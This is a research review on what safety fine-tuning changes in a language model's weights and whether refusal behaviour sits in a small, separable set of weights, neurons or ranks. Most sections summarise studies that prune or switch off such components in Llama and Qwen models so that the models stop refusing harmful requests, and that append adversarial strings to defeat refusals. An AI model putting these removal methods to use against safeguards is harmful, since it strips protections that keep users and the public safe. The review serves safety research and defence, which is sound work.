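# What safety fine-tuning changes in a language model's weights, and whether the changes are localised

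## How safety fine-tuning works and what it means for a change to be localised

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Safety fine-tuning is a late stage of training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, while still answering ordinary ones. It does this by changing the weights. Researchers disagree about whether the change is confined to a few identifiable weights or spread across the whole network. The answer matters because developers publish the weights of many models, and further training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

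### From base model to aligned model

Developers usually train a model in three stages: pretraining, instruction fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*). The request "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars" illustrates the difference between them.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes the result as a map of the statistical distribution of human language. A model at this stage, called a base model, continues documents. Given the line about the scam email, it might treat the line as one item in a list of writing exercises and produce the next item, or it might produce an email if that is the more likely continuation.

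Instruction fine-tuning trains the base model to carry out requests. This can make it much more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At this stage, the model responds to the scam request by writing a scam email. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, includes one such email, whose writer claims to have lost everything in a robbery and to need money to get home.

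After safety training, the Llama 2 model refused the same request. It called scam emails unethical and possibly illegal, and offered to help with something else. The comparison is imperfect because Meta also included safety demonstrations in the supervised stage, and the earlier model may already have trained on some of them.

Real training recipes blur the stages in this way. Meta collected only a few thousand written safety demonstrations before moving on to training from human preferences, where it used roughly 0.1 million safety examples alongside 0.9 million helpfulness examples. The more recent recipe for the open model Olmo 3, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a dataset in its safety category, supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples and 2,203 of the preference pairs. Chat, mathematics and logic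 puzzles each supply far more. The difference between a base model's weights and the finished model's is therefore due in large part to training unrelated to safety.

The goal of safety training has also changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Older training taught a model to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. In the newer method, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still get a high one. The main studies of where safety lies in the weights used small open models such as Llama 2, which learned the older behaviour, and nobody has shown that their findings also hold for models trained with the newer method.

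### The training objectives

Let x stand for a request, y⁺ for the answer that the trainers prefer, y⁻ for a worse answer, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y. Supervised safety fine-tuning minimises

−E[ log π(y⁺ | x) ]

where E means the average over the training examples. In words: make the approved answer as probable as possible. For a harmful request the approved answer is a refusal, and for an ordinary one it is a helpful reply. The harmful answer does not appear in the formula at all. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one.

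Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses both answers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, π₀, and minimises

−E[ log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ) ]

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Each ratio measures how much more likely an answer is now than under the frozen copy from the start of the stage. Training aims to make this ratio larger for the good answer than for the bad one.

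At the start of training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the good answer 148 times likelier (a logarithm of 5) and the bad answer 148 times less likely (a logarithm of −5). The quantity inside σ is then 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1, and the loss is 0.31. The pair's influence on the weights also falls by nearly half, because DPO scales down the updates from pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

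Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model on people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly without moving far from its starting behaviour. The version of unlearning that Jain and colleagues study adds a term to the supervised objective to directly lower the probability of the worse answer.

RLHF and DPO both keep the model's output probabilities close to those it started with. These probabilities can shift a lot after a tiny change in the weights and stay nearly the same after a big one. The objectives therefore don't determine which weights will change, so researchers have to examine the weights to find out.

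### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. A 7-billion-weight Llama model has 32 blocks. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in that Llama model). Each block then adds its output to this vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

Each block contains two layers. The attention layer moves information between positions, updating each token's vector using the vectors of that token and the tokens before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Both layers add their outputs to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus all the outputs so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*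 (2026) bases its account on this fact. After the last block, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

The working part of a layer is a weight matrix W, a rectangular table of weights that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. An MLP layer has two such matrices (newer designs add a third) with a simple non-linear function in between. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write the whole layer as a sum:

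MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each term is what one neuron, a hidden unit of the layer, adds to the residual stream. The vector vᵢ is a row of the second weight matrix and stays fixed after training. The neuron's activation, mᵢ, depends on the input and scales vᵢ.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which in turn changes its activations. Activations can change even in layers whose weights stayed the same, because those layers receive a different residual stream from the layers below. A study of activations can therefore find changes in layers where a study of weights finds none. Studies also define "neuron" differently. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a single entry of a weight matrix. One hidden unit involves thousands of such entries, so the paper's percentages of "neurons"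 are not comparable with those from studies that count hidden units.

### Describing a weight update

The weight update ΔW is the weights after a training stage minus the weights before it. Studies differ in which model they use as "before". Jain and colleagues subtract the instruction-tuned model from the safety-tuned one. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, subtract the base model separately from the developer's finished model and from a version they fine-tuned on safe answers alone.

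The standard tool for taking an update apart is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction v and produces output along one direction u, with strength s. (These v's are unrelated to the neuron vectors above.) The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention the strongest piece comes first. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces whose strength is not zero. Here is an update of rank one:

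```
ΔW = | 3  4 |
     | 6  8 |
```

ΔW has a single piece, with v = (0.6, 0.8), u ≈ (0.45, 0.89) and s ≈ 11.2. The input (3, 4) gives the output (25, 50), while (4, −3) and all its multiples give (0, 0). Those multiples make up the null space of ΔW. Every output is a multiple of (1, 2), so no output has a component along the perpendicular direction (2, −1), which spans the null space of the transpose. An update like this changes the layer's response to some inputs and leaves its response to others unchanged.

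A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions, and projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps only the part that lies within it. Projecting (5, 0) onto the direction (1, 2) gives (1, 2), and the remainder, (4, −2), is perpendicular to it. Ponkshe and colleagues apply the same operation to whole matrices. They take the strongest output directions of a safety update as a candidate "safety subspace", then split any later update into the parts inside and outside it.

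A "small" update can mean one that changes few weights or one that has low rank. These are separate properties, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The update above has rank one, the lowest possible for a matrix that is not zero, yet it changes all four entries. An update that adds 1 to the two diagonal entries changes half as many weights but has rank two. Real updates contain a little of every direction, so researchers need a cut-off when they measure rank. Jain and colleagues count how many of the strongest pieces are needed to reach 99 per cent of the sum of the squared strengths. Low rank is sometimes a design choice rather than a finding. For example, LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power, restricts every update to a low rank.

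### Three questions in the word "localised"

A claim that safety is localised may concern where the weights changed, which weights the behaviour depends on, or whether those weights can be altered without harming the model's other abilities. Researchers can answer the first question just by comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning. To answer the second, they remove or replace parts of the model and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. The third requires the same intervention, plus a test of the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

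A toy model with three weights shows that the weights changed by safety training can differ from the weights that refusal depends on. Weight a carries the meaning of a request into the model. Pretraining set it to 1, and safety training left it there. Weight b turns a harmful meaning into a refusal, and safety training raised it from 0 to 1. Weight c turns a harmless meaning into a useful answer, and it drifted from 1 to 1.2 because the training mix also contained ordinary requests.

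| Weight | Did it move? | Do refusals need it? | Can one set it to zero and keep ordinary answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | No | Yes | No |
| b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| c | Yes | No | No |

Fine-tuning changed weights b and c, refusal depends on a and b, and only b is separable from capability. Three researchers who each measured one of these properties could report three different locations for safety and all be right. Real networks may also have redundant weights. If either of two weights is enough to produce a refusal, the model still refuses when one is zeroed, so an experimenter who removes weights one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

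Research on other behaviours suggests that these questions can have different answers outside toy models too. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. To locate each fact, they corrupted the input, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see where the right answer came back. They then overwrote the facts with rank-one edits at various layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well an edit worked, and knowing where the fact had appeared to be stored added 0.1 percentage points.

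Earlier work had traced truthfulness to 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units of the attention layers) in a 7-billion-weight model. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the best possible edit at those 16 heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning across all the heads did. But the best edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, as did edits at 5 of the 24 single heads they tried. The success of the first edit is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is localised in those 16 heads.

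Their edits add a trained signal, which gives an experimenter more freedom than setting weights to zero, so the result applies less directly to studies that only delete parts of a model. Still, it seems reasonable to ask of any localisation study what happens when the same intervention is made elsewhere in the model.

### How studies score safety and utility

Most studies express safety as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse or answers harmfully. Utility is performance on ordinary tasks. Studies vary a good deal in how they measure both.

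Wei and colleagues give the model 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and count a reply as compliant if it lacks the usual refusal phrases. They measure utility as average accuracy on six standard tests of reading, inference and general knowledge. Ponkshe and colleagues have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, grade each reply to AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5, and they measure utility on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues measure toxicity rather than refusal, using a classifier to score the model's text when it continues prompts chosen to provoke abuse. A model could stop swearing and still explain how to commit fraud, so some of the disagreement between these groups may arise because they studied different behaviours.

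Counting refusal phrases takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can both overcount and undercount successful attacks. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the example of a model that replies "I think it's illegal to do so", or prints a row of hash signs. Neither reply contains a listed phrase, so both count as successful attacks. The method can also miss partly harmful answers. Replies like the hash signs are the bigger concern for research on weights, because a model with some of its weights deleted may produce nonsense, which the method would count as a successful attack. Running a utility test alongside offers some protection if the test can detect the damage.

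A model or classifier used as a judge reads the whole reply and can recognise nonsense, but judges differ in what they count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under an automated attack. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the evaluator and the model. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found rates of 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 per cent for the other. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 replies. The 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had marked as harmful. Phrase matching missed 7 of those 48 and wrongly flagged 27 other replies, while the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, missed 21 and wrongly flagged 6.

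Some of these splits come from differing definitions. Asked for fake news, one model wrote an obvious joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. Phrase matching counts that as a success because the model did not refuse, but a person may consider it harmless. The success rate also depends on the cut-off. With one judge's grades from 1 to 5, counting grades of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two popular judges across 25 models and 10 attacks and found that the gap between them varied with the model and the attack, so no fixed correction would remove it.

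Evaluators still agree on large effects. When Wan and colleagues compared the automated attack with a direct intervention on the model's activations, every evaluator ranked the intervention ahead by 58 to 91 percentage points. An effect is therefore probably real if refusals almost disappear, but a difference of three or four points between two methods may be due to the judge.

Neither score shows whether a model refuses too much. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, therefore add an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. They gave the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B further safety training, first supervised and then with DPO, and tested it on requests in 60 languages. Attack success fell from 21.5 per cent to 4.3 after the supervised stage and 2.9 after DPO. Over-refusal rose from 2.7 per cent to 28.4, then fell to 19.8 after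 DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83 per cent to about 76. The over-refusal figures may be somewhat high, since human reviewers judged only 65 per cent of the supposedly harmless requests to be harmless. Even so, measuring only attack success would have missed the increase in refusals and the loss of accuracy.

### The three positions

Wei and colleagues argue that safety depends on a small set of weights that can be separated from those behind general ability. Jain and colleagues argue that safety training adds a small transformation that acts mainly on unsafe inputs and leaves the rest of the model largely unchanged. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that safety is distributed, because they find no subspace that serves safety alone. Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion because they trace the effect of DPO to slight shifts across all MLP neurons.

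## The view that safety rests on a small, separable set of weights

To refuse a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model must understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal and write a sentence declining. Much of this is ordinary language ability, so Wei and colleagues looked for the weights that are necessary for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. If there are few such weights, that might explain why a little further training weakens refusals so easily. Their 2024 study used the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, because the weights were public and Meta had trained the models extensively for safety. The study founded this line of research, and most later work either uses its method or disputes it.

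### Scoring individual weights

The method starts with two sets of examples. The safety set pairs harmful instructions from AdvBench with refusals the 7B model generated. The utility set contains ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, with safety-related examples removed. Each score is an average over 128 pairs from one of the sets.

For each pair, the loss L is −log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. The score of a weight w is

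I(w) = average of | w × ∂L/∂w |

The SNIP score of a weight w is the absolute value of w × ∂L/∂w, where the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L changes as w changes. Setting w to zero changes w by its full value, so the score estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. A weight of −0.2 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.4, while a weight of 0.7 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.14, so deleting the larger weight should change the loss less. SNIP comes from research on pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting weights they don't need.

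Every weight gets one score from the safety set and another from the utility set. Here are ten invented weights, with the average size of each gradient:

| Weight | Value | Safety gradient | Safety score | Utility gradient | Utility score | In the top three for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.54 | both |
| 2 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.02 | safety |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.40 | utility |
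| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.02 | neither |
| 5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.03 | safety |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.03 | neither |
| 7 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.28 | utility |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.16 | neither |
| 9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 | neither |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.07 | neither |

Weights 1, 2 and 5 rank highest for safety, and weights 1, 3 and 7 rank highest for utility. Removing the top utility weights from the safety list leaves weights 2 and 5, which the experimenter sets to zero. Weight 1 has the highest safety score but stays because it matters even more for ordinary answers. In the real models, Wei and colleagues ranked weights separately within each row of each matrix, comparing each weight only with others that feed the same output. They also tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two lists.

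The score estimates the effect of deleting one weight while all the others stay in place. It cannot predict the effect of deleting over a hundred million weights at once, and it will be low for a weight whose function other weights can take over. Testing the selection therefore requires removing the selected weights together.

### Scoring directions

The second version of the method works on ranks, the simple pieces into which the singular value decomposition splits a matrix. Wei and colleagues call it ActSVD. They run the safety examples through a layer, record its outputs and find the directions in which those outputs are strongest. Let Πˢ be the projection that keeps only these directions, and Πᵘ the matching projection for the ordinary examples. The part of the weight matrix to remove is

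D = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

where I leaves a vector unchanged. Read from right to left, the formula takes the layer's output, keeps the part along the safety directions, and then discards whatever lies along the utility directions. The edited matrix is W − D.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, and that refusals use the direction (0.6, 0.8), the safety direction, while ordinary answers use (1, 0), the utility direction. A harmful request produces the output (3, 4), which lies entirely along the safety direction. Removing the part along the utility direction leaves (0, 4), and subtracting this from the original output gives (3, 0). Now take an ordinary output of (5, 0). Its part along the safety direction is (1.8, 2.4). Removing the utility part of that leaves (0, 2.4), so the edited layer produces (5, −2.4). The component that ordinary answers use is still 5, but the other component is no longer zero.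 The edit leaves ordinary outputs unchanged only if the safety and utility directions are perpendicular.

### What removal did to Llama 2

The table shows some of the best results Wei and colleagues got when they asked the edited models harmful questions in the usual way. The ranks are upper limits for each matrix.

| Model | Removed | Attack success rate | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | nothing | 0 | 0.58 |
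| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 7B | 6 of 4,096 ranks | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 13B | 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 13B | 120 of 5,120 ranks, other cut-offs | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The paper's main claim is that removing under 3 per cent of weights, or about 2.5 per cent of ranks, raises attack success from 0 to over 90 per cent while accuracy stays above 0.5. This is true of both models in ordinary use when weights are removed, but the claim needs qualifying for ranks. With ranks removed, attack success on the 7B model reached only about 70 per cent in ordinary use, and passed 90 per cent only when the testers also attacked the model, for example by appending a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals. On the 13B model, it passed 90 per cent in ordinary use only at a setting that reduced accuracy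 to 0.52.

An accuracy above 0.5 is also less reassuring than it may seem, because random guessing would score about 0.36. The accuracy is an average of seven scores, three from tests with two answer options and four from tests with four. (ARC, a science exam, counts twice, for its easy and its hard questions.) The fall from 0.58 to 0.51 therefore removes about a third of the 7B model's margin over guessing. The rank edits did not measurably reduce the same model's accuracy, so they are better evidence that safety is separable, even though they removed less of the model's safety.

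Refusal weakened gradually as weights were removed. After losing 0.93 per cent of its weights, the 13B model complied with only 16 per cent of harmful requests made without an adversarial string. Adding an adversarial string, which never worked on the intact model, raised this to 92 per cent. The pruned model's accuracy was 0.60.

The subtraction step was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without sparing those that ordinary tasks need, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its accuracy dropped to about 0.35, the level of guessing. Removing only the most important safety rank in each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. The weights that matter most for writing a refusal seem to be those that matter for writing any text. Only the safety weights that remain after the general-purpose ones are subtracted can be separated.

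Wei and colleagues measured the overlap between the top 5 per cent of weights for safety and the top 5 per cent for utility in each layer, dividing the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was larger in attention layers than in MLP layers, and a comparison of the strongest 100 output directions showed the same pattern. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) later reported that the loss of general ability during safety training comes mainly from updating a small group of attention heads, and that skipping those heads during training avoids much of the loss without making the model less safe.

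Wei and colleagues also tried a more common way of locating a behaviour, training a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head in the 7B model to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. The classifiers for about half of the 1,024 heads were more than 95 per cent accurate, and the worst was 78 per cent accurate. Removing the most predictive heads damaged refusals less than removing the weights chosen by subtraction, at any given level of the model's general accuracy. Information about harmfulness is available almost everywhere in the network, so finding it in a component is weak evidence that refusal depends on that component.

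Selecting the weights worked about as well when the safety examples contained only the opening judgement of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", as when they contained the whole reply. The selected weights therefore probably have more to do with the decision to refuse than with the explanation that follows.

### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tried to give safe behaviour to a model that lacked it. They trained three base models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on ordinary conversations, then used DPO to make a safer version of each. They ran the versions from before and after DPO on the same text and gave each neuron (a hidden unit in an MLP layer) a change score, the root mean square difference between its activations in the two versions.

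The test was a form of activation patching. While the earlier model wrote its answer, the experimenters ran the safer model on the same text at every step and copied the activations of the neurons with the highest change scores into the earlier model. They settled on 20,000 neurons, or 5.7 per cent of the total in Llama 2, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma.

A trained scoring model rated the answers, with lower scores for safer ones. On the main test set, Llama 2 scored −2.4 before safety training and −11.8 after it. The earlier model with patched neurons scored −12.0. Chen and colleagues report that patching recovers over 90 per cent of the safer model's performance, which is correct if recovery is measured as the ratio of the two scores. As a share of the improvement from DPO, recovery on this test set is complete for Llama 2, 97 per cent for Mistral and 81 per cent for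 Gemma. On HarmBench it ranges from 71 to 82 per cent. These are large effects for so few neurons. Copying randomly chosen neurons, matched in number within each layer, had no effect, and five training runs with different random seeds produced lists of neurons that overlapped by more than 95 per cent.

The training method probably makes the effect look more localised. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which learns one multiplier for each neuron and leaves the original weights unchanged. They applied it only to MLP layers, so the attention weights could not change. They acknowledge that developers often update all the weights and that the effect of this on safety neurons is unknown. The copied activations also reflect more than the neurons' own contribution, since each value depends on what the safer model computed in earlier layers.

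Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that safety depends on few neurons, but suggest that those neurons are not used only for safety. The researchers trained another version of each model to be more helpful, and about 15,000 of the neurons that changed most were also on the safety list. Copying the helpful model's activations for the shared neurons into the safe Llama 2 raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and lowered its safety score by 9.7. Copying in the opposite direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful. Safety and helpfulness apparently depend on different activations of the same neurons.

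### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2024, presented at ICLR 2026), Li and Kim suggest why a few units might be enough. They adapt the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it which format to answer in. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the older hypothesis for leaving terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Li and Kim avoid some of this problem by considering only models that can already carry out harmful requests. Such a model has the knowledge it needs, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, along with a few stock phrases for refusals. They expect a small number of units to handle this because choosing between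 two options is a simple task.

Li and Kim first looked for signs of a choice between refusing and complying. They compared a model's internal vectors for a harmful request with its vectors for the same request followed by the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer. The vectors for the bare request were closer to those for the refusal in safety-trained models, and closer to those for the compliant answer in models with instruction training alone. This pattern held in every block of the network, including the first. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient, and it doesn't show how many units the choice depends on.

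Li and Kim's main experiment sorts units into four kinds. A unit is a neuron of an MLP layer or a channel of an attention layer, with all the weights attached to it. Its score on a dataset is the variance of its activation multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights, so a unit scores highly if it varies a lot and has a strong effect on what follows. Units with low scores on both safety and utility data are redundant. Of the others, those with the largest difference in favour of safety are safety-critical, those with the largest difference in favour of utility are utility-critical, and the rest are complex, meaning that they contribute to both. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1.3 per cent of units are safety-critical, 13.3 per cent utility-critical, 14.8 per cent redundant and 70.6 per cent complex. These shares depend on cut-offs that Li and Kim chose by trying various removal ratios and checking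 how much each one damaged the model.

They then removed each kind of unit and measured attack success with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation:

| Model | Removed | Attack success, system prompt (%) | Attack success, no system prompt (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | nothing | 3 | 18 | 58.3 |
| | safety-critical (1.3%) | 19 | 84 | 56.9 |
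| | utility-critical (13.3%) | 23 | 48 | 42.7 |
| | redundant (14.8%) | 6 | 19 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | nothing | 2 | 29 | 61.2 |
| | safety-critical (1.4%) | 80 | 93 | 57.6 |
| | utility-critical (6.8%) | 16 | 24 | 44.4 |
| | redundant (6.6%) | 1 | 24 | 60.8 |

The rows for redundant units serve as a control. Removing eleven times as many of these units from Llama 2 barely changed its refusals, so the effect of removing the safety-critical units is not simply due to making the model smaller. Without its safety-critical units, Llama 2 complied with 84 per cent of harmful requests when there was no system prompt, but only 19 per cent when there was one. Most of its ability to refuse evidently remained, and a few sentences of instruction were enough to bring it out. Llama 3 did not recover in the same way.

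If safety depends on these units, protecting them during later training should preserve it. Li and Kim tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, and using GPT-4 to identify highly harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests. The share of such answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent with no units frozen, to 7.2 per cent with the safety-critical units and the top 6 per cent of complex units frozen, and to 4.5 per cent with all units of both kinds frozen. Freezing helped less with Llama 3. After fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary instruction dataset, the share rose from 3 per cent to 37.2 with no units frozen, 28.2 with the smaller set frozen and 23.6 with the larger set frozen. Freezing barely changed accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks.

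Freezing about 72 per cent of the units in Llama 2 gave the strongest protection, but that is not a small set. Li and Kim point out that LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, led to more harmful answers than full fine-tuning did (25.2 per cent), so limiting the update does not by itself protect safety. This is fair, but LoRA can still alter every entry of the matrices it is applied to, so a closer comparison would be to freeze the same number of randomly chosen units. Wei and colleagues froze individual weights in Llama 2 and found that this hardly helped.

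Li and Kim also took the original Llama-7B base model and trained only its redundant units, 20 per cent of the total, to follow instructions. This model scored 3.5 on the first turn of a conversation benchmark, against 2.83 for a model with all its weights trained. It also did better at school mathematics, with 13.4 per cent against 8.8, but worse on a broad knowledge test. Li and Kim expect safety training to work the same way, but this experiment tested only general instruction training. If it does, where a behaviour ends up depends partly on which units the trainers allowed to change.

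### Newer models and direct searches

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) extended the case to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They gave each attention head and each MLP neuron an on/off switch, rather than scoring components one by one. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the switches to find a small group of components whose removal stops the model refusing. In the Llama model the group contained 3.03 per cent of heads and 0.79 per cent of neurons. Switching it off raised attack success from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent, and from 7.9 to 81.5 per cent on a different benchmark, AgentHarm. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers, so these figures do not depend on matching refusal phrases. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.7 to 64.2 per cent in Llama and from 77.1 to 74.9 per cent in Qwen.

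Yu and colleagues also ran a safety circuit by itself, with only 0.32 per cent of Llama's heads and 1.38 per cent of its neurons switched on. Attack success was zero, and they conclude that the circuit is sufficient for safe behaviour. The evidence for this is weak because the reported test covers only harmful requests, and a network with about 99 per cent of its parts switched off could also score zero by producing nonsense or refusing everything. Yu and colleagues recognise this problem in another experiment, where a flawed version of their method reduced both attack success and mathematics accuracy to zero.

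Other researchers have trained small sets of weights to make models safer. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count each whole row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. They find that safety neurons make up less than 1 per cent of the parameters and lie mostly in attention layers. Tuning these neurons reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score from 65.5 to 2.0. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 1 per cent of the weights in unaligned models for 100 steps, which cut the success rate of attacks by over half.

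These results show that a small set of weights is enough to change the behaviour, but they don't rule out other sets. In Wang and Veitch's work on truthfulness, randomly chosen attention heads often worked just as well.

### From broken refusals to stored safety

When a model stops refusing after someone removes part of it, the refusals must have depended on that part. This does not show that safety is located or stored there, as many researchers go on to say. Yu and colleagues also searched neurons and attention heads separately. Removing 0.32 per cent of neurons raised the success rate of attacks on Llama to 96.1 per cent, and removing 8.9 per cent of heads raised it to 60.2 per cent. The two groups have no members in common, yet removing either one eliminates most refusals. Refusal is probably a process with several steps, and it fails if any step fails. Removal experiments find components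 that the process needs, and there may be several small sets of them.

If safety depends on a particular set of weights, a search should also find the same set whichever harmful requests it uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten safety datasets. They applied Wei and colleagues' method to each dataset and divided the number of weights selected for all ten by the number selected for at least one. For Llama-2-7B-chat, this overlap was between 0.29 and 0.42, depending on the cut-off. It fell to between 0.17 and 0.24 when they excluded weights that also mattered for utility. With Zhao and colleagues' method, the overlap for the same model was 0.62 before this exclusion and 0.16 after it. Li and colleagues conclude that either there is no well-defined safety region or current methods cannot find it reliably. Ponkshe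 and colleagues, whose evidence comes from weight updates, think no such region exists.

The overlap measure is strict, so its figures make the agreement look weaker than it is. If ten lists of 100 weights shared 69 members and otherwise had nothing in common, there would be 69 shared weights and 310 unshared ones, for a score of 69 divided by 379, or 0.18. Ten random lists, each with 1 per cent of a model's weights, would score practically zero. A stable core therefore seems likely to exist, along with many weights whose selection depends on the dataset. But the share of weights that the method labels "safety-critical" should not be read as a fixed property of the model.

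Deletion is also a crude way to test what a component does. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a 2026 study of models that process images as well as text, notes that setting an activation to zero can give later layers a value they never normally receive, causing failures unrelated to safety. The study instead replaces each neuron's activation with its average, compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons, and repeats the search afterwards to find backups that take over when the first neurons are gone. Wei and colleagues compared their selection with other ranked selections, such as the top-scoring weights and the most predictive heads. In a separate experiment, deleting 10 per cent of weights at random reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and noticeably weakened refusals. General damage can therefore account for some loss of safety, but it is unlikely to account for most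 of it, given Li and Kim's redundant units and the rank edits that left accuracy intact.

Wei and colleagues scored replies by checking for refusal phrases, so their figure of 92 per cent for the 7B model may include some broken replies. Their accuracy tests might not detect this problem, because they compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer options without having it write anything. Yu and colleagues found an effect of similar size using a classifier as judge, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain the whole result.

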